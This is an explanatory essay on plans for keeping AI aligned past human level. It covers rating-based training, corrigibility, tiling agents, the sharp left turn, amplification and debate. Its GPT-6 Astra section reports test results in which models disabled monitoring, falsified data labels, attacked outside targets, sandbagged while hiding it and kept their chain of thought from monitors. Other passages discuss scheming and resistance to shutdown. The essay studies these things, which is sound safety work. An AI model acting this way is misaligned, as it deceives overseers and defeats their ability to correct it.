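# Plans for taking AI beyond human level while keeping it aligned

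## What changes when AI passes human level

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its legitimate overseers intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. A system that follows instructions only while somebody is checking is not aligned in this sense.

Several companies and research groups have published plans for taking AI past expert level, the level at which an AI does all relevant intellectual work about as well as the best human specialists. Superintelligence is further still: AI that is far better than the best humans, and than large human organisations, at nearly all intellectual work. Today's methods for keeping AI aligned depend on someone being able to judge the AI's work, and people lose that ability past expert level. All the plans face this problem, though they disagree about a great deal else.

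### Training by ratings

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, which leaves it able to continue any text, helpful or not. They then turn it into a useful assistant, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one. Because human marking is slow and expensive, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks, and they increasingly have AI systems do the marking from written instructions. The main model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the main model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly.

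An answer's score is q + e, where q is how good the answer is and e is how much better it looks than it is. Training raises this sum without a separate measure of q.

While the rater can check the work, e stays small. Someone who reads French will catch the mistakes in a French paragraph, so the only dependable way to get a higher score is to write a better paragraph. But suppose the work is a 40,000-line change to an operating system, which the rater skims and tests in a few places. A sound version gets the same score as one with a fault in a part that nobody reads, so training no longer favours the sound one. Training then starts to do harm, because tidy comments, a confident summary and code that passes the rater's few tests all raise e, and they usually take less effort than getting the code right. Raters' random slips average out over thousands of comparisons, but a mistake they make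 every time does not, and the model learns to produce work that triggers it.

The failure is also hard for developers to detect. They check whether training worked largely by having people, or models much like the raters, review the results, and the results look good to those reviewers.

Ratings are a weaker check on alignment than on ordinary quality, because raters can score what a system did but not what it would have done unobserved. A system with the intended goals and one that merely produces what its overseers like to see can therefore earn identical ratings throughout training. This problem gets worse as the supervision gap grows, which is the difference in ability between an AI system and whoever judges its work.

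In mathematics and programming, a machine can often check an AI system's answer in place of a human rater, and a formal proof checker rejects a false step however convincing it looks. But nobody has a program that checks whether an AI system has the right goals. Because so much important work has no such checker, researchers study scalable oversight, which tries to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system, usually with AI help.

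### Faster, more numerous, broader, better

"Smarter than humans" covers several different advantages, and they do not all widen the supervision gap in the same way.

An AI can work faster than a person. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) asks readers to picture a researcher in a time warp who lives through ten days for every day outside. An AI can also run as many copies at once. About two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks independently) at the same time during peak use in October 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Finally, an AI can cover more fields than one person. One model can work through a contract, a protein assay and a memory bug in an afternoon, while a firm would need three specialists who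 would then have to explain things to each other.

An AI has a qualitative advantage over humans if it can think of or understand things that they cannot. Dogs, for example, could not work out what a mortgage is, however many of them there were and however long they had. The equivalent for humans would be a plan that no person could follow even if an AI fully explained its reasons.

Overseers can deal with an AI's advantages in speed, copies and breadth, though doing so takes substantial resources. They can slow the system down, inspect a random sample of its work, or put together a panel of specialists. These measures work because someone can still understand any single piece of the work. They don't help against a qualitative advantage, because the sampled piece is as hard to understand as the rest. So moving from expert-level AI to AI with a qualitative advantage, here called the transition,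 is a separate problem from making expert-level AI behave.

The line between having more AIs and having smarter ones is blurry, because enough copies of a human-level AI may achieve what a smarter one would. A hundred thousand fast copies exchanging notes might work out things that no person could, much as an aircraft company builds a machine that no single employee fully understands.

Expert level is also hard to define, because AI ability is so uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update of 18 November 2026 on AI use inside the company, reports that agents working alone had success rates of 79% at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models. Training partly explains this unevenness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology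 Review, explains that reinforcement learning has driven gains where a machine can check solutions, but developers find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

The same article describes tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs Cotra. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models on both checkable tasks and tasks that call for judgement. The models were asked to design new evaluations of AI, but produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

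So the supervision gap will probably open field by field, as AI passes human level in each. The order is unfortunate, because AI raters and AIs that do alignment research both have to weigh arguments that no machine can check, which is among the things current models do worst.

### Four routes past expert level

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes four routes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it places at about human level, to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Several could operate at once. The routes imply steps of different size and speed, and so different amounts of warning.

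Scaling means larger training runs and more computing power. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". Nobody knows how much this growth will increase ability. Ability would grow linearly if each equal gain took ten times the compute, and exponentially if it rose in proportion to compute. Scaling is the easiest route to supervise, because each model resembles the last one and data centres take time to build.

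A new paradigm, meaning a change in how developers build or train AI, could cause a capability jump of almost any size at an unpredictable time. There is a modest precedent. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. After a larger change, developers might also learn little about the new kind of system from safety tests on the old kind.

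In recursive improvement, AI speeds up the research that produces its more capable successor, which then speeds up the research further. In exponential growth, a quantity A grows at a rate kA, and every doubling takes the same time. If the percentage growth rate itself rises in proportion to A, so that A grows at kA², each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next takes six, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. This is called hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues do not expect any real system to follow it to the end, because frictions normally slow the growth and turn the curve into an S. They also say that nobody knows where the frictions would set in for AI research. Recursive improvement could make the step both large and fast, and it gives more and more of the work on each successor to a system that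 people may already have trouble judging.

The remaining route is to run many expert-level agents as a collective, which might outdo any human organisation without needing a new model. The size of the gain depends on how well the agents work together, but operators could add agents as quickly as they can get chips, and a given budget will run more agents each year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years. Training by ratings is poorly suited to collectives because raters judge the answers of one agent, and a group can go wrong even when every message in it looks fine.

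### How near the transition is

By late 2026, the debate had shifted from whether AI speeds up AI research to how much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

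Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to METR's main conclusion, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress in the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Luisa Rodriguez, reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

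These numbers deserve some caution. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right, but the redactions leave outsiders taking the 80% figure largely on trust, and that figure is what distinguishes recursive improvement from a good year of ordinary progress.

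Cotra, who did not work on the assessment and writes in a personal capacity, takes the doubling as given and asks how much faster the researchers must be working. Capability comes from training compute and better algorithms. If compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, output is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she arrives at roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. She calls her figure very uncertain, and the equal weights are an assumption. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence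 within a year.

Some well-known forecasters changed their forecasts substantially after METR published. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline forecast now puts an intelligence explosion in 2027 and that Paul Christiano sees a material risk of AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously but thinks people have over-corrected, and he tells readers to be ready for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

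Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that AI can handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark scores suggest. Using the jobs that people inside AI companies actually give it, he estimates that the longest tasks AI can finish 80% of the time are about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure adjusted upwards for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

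Naam's figures conflict less with METR's than they first appear to. An 80% bar is strict, given that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is up from 23% in March, although OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers choose to delegate may explain part of the gain. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people and less from fully autonomous work. A tool that fails often can still double the output of somebody who catches the failures. Naam's data therefore count against the idea that AI is about to run research alone, but are much weaker evidence on whether the pace of research has picked up.

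OpenAI's own trend is milder than Anthropic's. The Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the capability index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about a sixth faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the first report of the series, from September, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while people still set the research priorities.

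This evidence does not establish when the hard part of the transition will begin. A sensible plan has to work if that happens in 2027, and should still work if it happens in 2032.

### Seven questions for any plan

The published plans use different vocabularies and often leave out different things. The same seven questions make them comparable.

1. At what level does it start? A plan for today's uneven systems can lean on human judgement in ways that a plan for expert-level AI cannot.
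2. What end state does it aim at? Some authors want superintelligence under human control, and others want to stop well short of it.
3. Which properties must hold? "Aligned" is too coarse to test. Corrigibility, an AI's accepting and supporting correction, retraining and shutdown by its overseers, is one candidate.
4. What evidence shows that they hold? Good ratings are weak evidence, for the reasons above, and they weaken as the supervision gap grows.
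5. Who or what supervises? If the answer is another AI, somebody has to say how they came to trust that one.
6. What stops the process? A usable answer names a measurement, a threshold, and a person with the authority to halt the work.
7. How much time does it need, and who supplies it? A developer can supply some from its own lead time, which is how far it is ahead of its nearest rival and so how long it can slow down without being overtaken. Anything longer has to come from an agreement with the rivals or from governments.

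## The properties that have to survive the transition

Plans that go all the way to superintelligence usually use a series of systems, each of which helps build the next. An argument that alignment lasts through the whole series works like a mathematical induction. The first step is to show that the initial system is aligned, at a level where people can still judge its work. The second is to show that any aligned system builds an aligned successor. If both claims are true, every later system is aligned, including those that no person could evaluate.

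Unlike the steps in a proof by induction, engineering steps will sometimes fail to preserve the property. If each step preserves it with probability r, and failures are independent, the chance that it survives n steps is rⁿ. Over 20 steps, 99% reliability per step gives about an 82% chance of survival, and 95% gives about 36%. A 99% chance of surviving all 20 requires about 99.95% reliability per step. Nobody could measure this reliability directly, because each step happens only once.

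These numbers hold only if nobody restores a lost property along the way. Suppose each step is 95% reliable, but developers test every successor before relying on it, catch nine failures in ten, and retrain until the property is back. The failure rate per step drops from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of the property surviving 20 steps rises from 36% to 90%. Even without those tests, if developers have a 50% chance of restoring a lost property at each later step, the chance that the current system has the property settles at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%.

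A plan can tolerate mediocre steps if developers can reliably repair failures. But they have to notice a failure first, which gets harder as the supervision gap grows. If they catch 95% of failures at the first step and five percentage points fewer at each later one, until they catch none at the twentieth, the properties have only about a 59% chance of surviving. Repair also depends on the faulty system allowing it. A scheming AI, which hides its own goals and behaves well to gain power later, would try to pass the tests and hand its goals on to its successors.

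The assumption that the steps are independent is also doubtful. The 5% chance of failure might come from doubt about whether a training method works at all. In that case the method either works at all 20 steps or fails at the start, and the overall chance of success is 95%. But a shared flaw is also harder to repair, because an AI checker trained by the same method may have the same blind spot.

Joe Carlsmith's essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* explains why r can change. Developers can test an AI only where misbehaviour would not do great harm, and must infer from those tests what it would do if it had a real chance to take control. Each more capable successor requires a new inference, with no second chance if it is wrong. An early success makes the next more likely, because it is evidence for the method and supplies a capable AI to help with the work. But safe tests become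 scarcer as AIs become more capable, and a system that is superhuman at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to.

### Six properties

A system can keep one part of alignment and lose another, so the induction has to cover each part separately. At least six properties have to survive the transition.

The most basic property is that the system has the intended goals. A system that had lost them would act differently when it believed nobody was checking, or when it could get away with taking control. Ordinary tests cover neither situation well.

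Corrigibility also has to survive the transition. A corrigible system would, for instance, report that its own off switch is broken. If a system were losing this property, its developer might find unexplained copies of the system, edited monitoring scripts, or a series of clever arguments for postponing the next retraining.

Honest reporting means the system tells its overseers what it did, what it found and how sure it is, even when the truth makes it look bad. People can check this by repeating a sample of the work. Honest mistakes should sometimes make the system look better and sometimes worse, so errors that mostly flatter it are a warning sign.

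Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Developers can measure it by telling a model to misbehave and counting how often the monitor detects the misbehaviour. Monitorability is probably the easiest of the six properties to track.

Sound judgement on work that nobody can check is much harder to track. An AI with good intentions could still approve a dangerous successor because it found a bad argument convincing. Signs of poor judgement would include verdicts that change when somebody rewords the question, and confident judgements that turn out wrong once a check becomes possible. METR found that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that their judgement is already weak.

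Finally, the system must be disposed to pass all of these properties on to its successors. Without that disposition, even perfect versions of the others could be lost after one generation. A system that had lost it might do careless safety research while working carefully elsewhere, or produce training data that favours its own quirks.

A loss of honesty or monitorability is especially dangerous because people rely on both to find out about the rest.

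### Why a proof is not available

If each system could prove its successor safe, there would be no need to multiply probabilities. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this would require. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them has no motive to change them, so that they repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

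The agent has to manage this without predicting its successor's actions in detail, because if it could predict a smarter system that well, it would already be as smart. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). The agent can still be confident about its successor in more abstract terms. The LessWrong entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers did not know which moves it would play against Kasparov but knew that it searched for winning ones.

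Suppose an agent A reasons in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic, and takes an action only if T proves the action safe. A is considering building B, a faster agent that follows the same rule.

1. A needs a proof in T that everything B does will be safe.
2. A cannot go through B's actions one by one, because it cannot predict them. It knows only B's rule.
3. From the rule, A can prove: "If B does x, then T proves that x is safe."
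4. A needs a different statement: "If B does x, then x is safe." To get there it must prove, inside T, that whatever T proves safe really is safe.
5. Löb's theorem blocks this. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P itself. So A can vouch only for those of B's actions that it has proved safe directly, and it would have to predict them to do that.

In the simplest case, P is "0 = 1". Then "if T proves P, then P" amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

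The general proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". If T proves S, it also proves that it proves S, and so it proves P. By the assumption, P is then true. T has therefore proved "if T proves S, then P", which is equivalent to S, so T proves S. It then also proves that it proves S, and P follows.

The result is odd because A would take any of B's actions if it saw B's proof, but it can't approve them in advance.

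One repair gives B a weaker system whose soundness A can prove. Every successor then reasons with weaker logic than its parent, so a chain that starts with 20 levels of trust runs out after 20 successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked at ways to leave the number of remaining levels unspecified, so that parent and successor can use the same system. But A can then prove only that its plans work up to some unspecified horizon, which is a poor fit for some goals.

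Too much trust in successors causes a problem of its own, the procrastination paradox. An agent that has to press a button at some point can keep proving that a later version of itself will press it, and so never press it. Notes from a MIRI workshop, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, report that existing solutions handle both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle, but call them "by no means satisfactory". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of this work took place.)

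A could also skip the proof of soundness and require B to act only on proofs in T and to pass the same rule on. A reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested this, and noted that the series could then never improve its basic logic. Nada Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) makes a related proposal for programs that rewrite themselves, in which every modification must carry a proof. That may work well for properties that can be written as a formula, but nobody knows how to write "pursues what its overseers intend" as one.

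*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objects more radically that the difficulty is illusory. Any agent that acts on T's proofs must already believe, outside the formal system, that T is sound, and it can extend this belief to proofs by other agents. People reason this way. But if the belief guides action, it works like an extra axiom, and A reasons in a stronger system than T. A successor that uses the stronger system raises the same problem.

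The remaining repair is to accept probabilities instead of proofs, since Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013. *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests* (Marquart 2017) describes one of the positive results that followed, logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone can prove them and learns to trust its own future beliefs without paradox. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they give little assurance about any particular step.

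*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves a tiling theorem for agents that choose whatever action they would have wanted to commit to in advance. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, given two assumptions. The first is that the world rewards only the agent's behaviour and not how it thinks, so the agent could do just as well by behaving as if it had modified itself. The second is that whenever a whole policy looks at least as good as the current one, each action in it does too. This means the agent sees no reason to stray from behaving that way. Demski and his co-authors call the second assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming that the agent trusts its own decisions. A later set of notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, weakens a related assumption by allowing the agent to mispredict its future choices. The error carries over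 without growing, but it still has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns.

It is unclear how much this obstacle matters for real systems. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* asks whether researchers could avoid it by keeping one part of the learning algorithm fixed while the AI it trains becomes very capable. Fallenstein and Soares themselves, in the abstract printed in MIRI's *New report* (2015), think it unlikely that real agents will base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. The theorem rules out a system that certifies its equals by its own standards, but it doesn't show that safe successors are impossible. Without that certification, r stays below one and plans must again rely on repair.

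### Whether corrigibility repairs itself

Repair would be far easier if the systems themselves wanted it, and Paul Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that they might. An AI that is trying to help its overseers may have a slightly wrong idea of what they want, but even a roughly right idea would include their obvious wish to find and fix such mistakes. The AI would therefore tell them about problems, leave them in control and help them build a better successor. Christiano describes a broad basin of attraction, in which a system that starts out corrigible enough becomes more so. Some plans for handing safety work to AI extend the idea to a "Basin of Good Deference".

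In a toy model, each generation corrects half of the error it inherits and adds one unit of new error. Total error then settles at two units, wherever it started. If each generation instead makes the inherited error 20% larger and still adds one unit, a series that starts with no error has about 187 units after 20 steps. Christiano expects the factor by which each generation multiplies inherited error to be below one for a sufficiently corrigible system. His critics expect it to rise above one as systems become more capable. Nobody has measured it.

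The critics start from incentives. As Marquart explains, a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and keeps that goal, so by default it resists correction. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong tried to design an exception in *Corrigibility* (2015). They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and separate sets of preferences for before and after someone presses it. If the agent expects more value from normal work, it has a reason to stop people pressing the button. If it expects more from shutting down, it has a reason to get the button pressed. The designers can add a compensating reward that makes the two exactly equal, so that the agent doesn't care which happens. But then it has no reason to keep the button working or to give its successor one, so this sort of corrigibility fails to tile.

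Yudkowsky went further in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that corrigibility conflicts with the general skill of reaching goals, so keeping a capable system corrigible is like teaching a system arithmetic while having it treat one false sum as true. The exception becomes harder to maintain as the system gets better at arithmetic.

Much of the disagreement stems from different accounts of why the AI accepts correction. Yudkowsky treats accepting correction as an exception attached to some other goal. In Christiano's account, the AI accepts correction because its overseers want to be able to correct it, so greater intelligence should make it better at cooperating.

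Yudkowsky also has a reply to this, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that defers to people because they know more about their own wishes has a reason to defer only while it is still learning those wishes. Once it believes it has learned enough, it no longer has that reason to accept correction, even if its conclusion is slightly wrong and people need to switch it off. Christiano's argument still holds if the AI cares about what people want now, including their wish to stay in charge, rather than about its own theory of what would be best for them. But both kinds of AI defer throughout training, so a developer could not use ratings to tell which kind they had.

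### The sharp left turn

The induction also assumes that one step is much like another. Soares disputes this assumption in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that at some point an AI's capabilities will suddenly extend to many new fields but its alignment will not. He calls this the sharp left turn.

His reason is that feedback corrects a capable system's beliefs and planning but not its goals. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry gets bad results in chemistry, and the same holds in every field, so capable systems tend towards accurate beliefs and good planning. No similar feedback pushes their goals towards what people intended, because a system can be excellent at chemistry with almost any goal. Soares gives the example of human evolution, where natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, which worked well enough until they became intelligent enough to invent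 contraception.

If he is right, an average reliability per step is misleading. Nineteen steps at 99% and one at 50% give about a 41% chance of getting through all 20, and the bad step would be hard to predict from the 19 good ones.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* (2022), separate the argument into three claims that could fail independently: that capabilities generalise quickly and widely, that alignment methods which used to work stop working, and that people cannot intervene in time. They also describe how alignment could survive the transition. A system that already has the right goals, and understands that rapid change could alter them, would try to protect them. This disposition to pass the properties on has to be in place before capabilities jump.

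Quintin Pope rejects the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that before culture, most of what a person learned died with them. Once people could pass knowledge on, it built up far faster than genes could change, and human ability rose sharply. AI developers train a model's knowledge and behaviour directly, on the accumulated written record, so they can't get a similar jump by preserving learning that used to be lost. Beren Millidge argues the opposite of Soares's conclusion in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, so he expects an AI to grasp human values in new situations before it can act effectively there.

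Pope's reply seems strong against the evolutionary argument, but it doesn't address the asymmetry in feedback. Millidge does, but he mainly shows that a capable AI would know what people value, while Soares worries that it would know and not care. The case for a sudden break is therefore weaker than the case for a gradual divergence, which would at least give developers something to measure.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

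In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two models in unusual detail. Astra misbehaved less in most tests, but its misbehaviour was harder to detect.

To compare Astra with Sol, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both models continue from there with simulated tools. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling monitoring or deleting data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. Astra still did better when OpenAI excluded cases where either model voiced this suspicion. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so this only partly rules out the possibility that Astra behaved better because it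 suspected a test.

Honest reporting apparently improved as well. In a simulated research task, the evaluation company Apollo Research caught Astra falsifying data labels in 0.17% of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36% of 100 runs. But at one of its higher reasoning settings, Astra mentioned in 41% of samples that it might be in a test, and Apollo does not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

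The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. So Astra is better at following stated limits than at inferring unstated ones, and the intended goals include doing both. AISI also looked for sabotage of AI safety research and found none. That test bears directly on whether a system would pass its properties on.

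Monitorability changed in the opposite direction. Most monitoring of current models relies on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI showed a second AI model, the monitor, Astra's chain of thought, Astra's actions, or both, and asked it a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had changed Astra's answer. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears, so a monitor that flags every case scores zero.

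The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol when it was given only the chain of thought, and usually when it was given everything, mainly because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closes when Astra reasons at length, but not in every test. In some tests, a planted hint shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave a separate, plausible reason for them. Monitors that were given only actions did better on Astra. This is partly a fluke, because in one exercise both models smuggled out the same confidential figures and Astra hid them more clumsily.

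OpenAI also tested how well each model can control its chain of thought when asked, for instance, to avoid certain words. A model that can do this could leave out whatever a monitor looks for.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about its chain of thought (OpenAI, 750–1,250 tokens of reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
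| Length of maths problem, in human working time, that it solves half the time with no written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The older GPT-5.5 scored only 1.7% on OpenAI's test. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate its maths score.

When OpenAI told the models to underperform on purpose and hide it, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught Sol almost every time but usually missed Astra. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model chose to do this. This matters a great deal for the induction because a model that deliberately does poor safety research looks much like one that finds the research hard.

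Monitoring still works on Astra in some settings. In several sabotage tests, monitors that saw its actions as well as its reasoning caught it nearly every time. Astra also could not hide a long calculation inside unrelated reasoning, so OpenAI thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a detailed critique on LessWrong, disputes this inference. Written reasoning can help with a forbidden task without revealing it, just as a plotter can write down train times in a notebook that the police read.

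The cause is also disputed. OpenAI reports that it did not knowingly reward or penalise what Astra writes in its chain of thought, and it links the change to Astra's growing ability to solve problems without writing anything. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* accepts that this explains much of the fall, but argues that the fall is too steep for this to explain all of it. If the earlier trend had held, Astra's general ability should have put it at five to nine minutes in the maths test. OpenAI's research from March had also found that reinforcement learning reduces control over the chain of thought, whereas in Astra it increased that control.

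One possible cause is recurrent depth, a design change that lets a model do more of its thinking internally before it writes the next word. OpenAI is confident that this was not a significant cause. If greater ability is the whole cause, every later generation will probably be harder to monitor, and repair will become less effective as the steps become more dangerous. If the cause is a design or training choice, it would be easier to reverse, at least for a developer willing to give up the benefits of that choice.

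Rivals may not be willing to keep their models' reasoning monitorable. OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Several safety experts worry less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, has urged the company to lead the industry toward a common standard for monitorability. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations.

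## Amplification and debate: supervision built from AI systems

After developers find a fault in a successor, they have to retrain it, which requires a judge that can tell its good work from its bad work. In 2018, two papers from OpenAI proposed building this judge from a person and AI systems. If the judge becomes more capable along with the systems it judges, the supervision gap need not grow.

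### Iterated amplification

A person with assistants can answer harder questions than the same person alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns this into a training loop. A person splits a question into subquestions, gives each one to a separate copy of a model, and combines the answers. The developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly. This makes the model a better assistant, so a person working with copies of it can take on harder questions, and the loop repeats.

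The main example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. The untrained model can't help, so a person answers small questions unaided, such as what a comparable tram line cost, and the model learns to copy those answers. Next the person estimates the construction cost of one design by asking the model about several comparable lines and how this project differs, then combining the answers. Once the model can estimate construction costs directly, the person can compare total costs by asking about construction, maintenance and disruption. A later round weighs cost against usefulness and risk. The person does only one small piece of thinking at a time, and the model learns their value judgements along with the facts.

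The tree of subquestions behind each answer grows quickly. If every question splits into five, one answer from a model that has gone through ten rounds replaces about ten million small judgements.

Christiano and his co-authors tested the loop on five toy problems. In one, the model saw a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after dozens of shuffles. A question about 40 shuffles can be split into two questions about 20. A hand-written program took the person's place. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as it did when trained directly on correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of splitting, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for direct training. So the loop can work even when nobody supplies the right answers to the hard questions. Christiano and his co-authors point out that the experiments don't test whether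 people can split up messy real problems.

The key assumption behind amplification is that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy. A weak form of this is enough, because a group that does 10% better than a single copy still gives the model something to learn. Proponents' main evidence is that human organisations regularly outdo their members. But organisations also fail at some things one person can do. A mathematician who has spent ten years on a subject may see a connection that nobody would reach by combining short answers from people who each know a fragment of it. Amplification probably copes well with an AI's speed, numbers and breadth, but is least convincing for the qualitative advantage that makes the transition hard.

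Amplification also assumes that training preserves alignment. People can inspect the group's reasoning, because a person directs the group and every subquestion is on record. But the model learns only from the answers, and Christiano and his co-authors expect that it may reach them in a totally different way. They welcome this, since solving a problem piece by piece is often inefficient. It is also a weakness for alignment, because good answers, like good ratings, don't show that the model shares the group's aims. Alignment has to carry over in every round of the loop, and nothing in the loop guarantees that it will.

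*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a partial remedy, in which the group also examines the model whenever the model changes. But the group consists of the person and copies of the model being examined, so if the model is already scheming, the copies are too.

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses the assistants to judge work instead of producing it. They help a person rate answers, a reward model learns the ratings, and a new model trains on them and becomes an assistant in the next round. The new model can then do better than anything the group could have written itself. The old problem with ratings also comes back, with the group as the rater. (OpenAI's later work on weak-to-strong generalisation leaves out the assistants and trains a strong model directly on a weaker one's labels.)

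### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to debate each other. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

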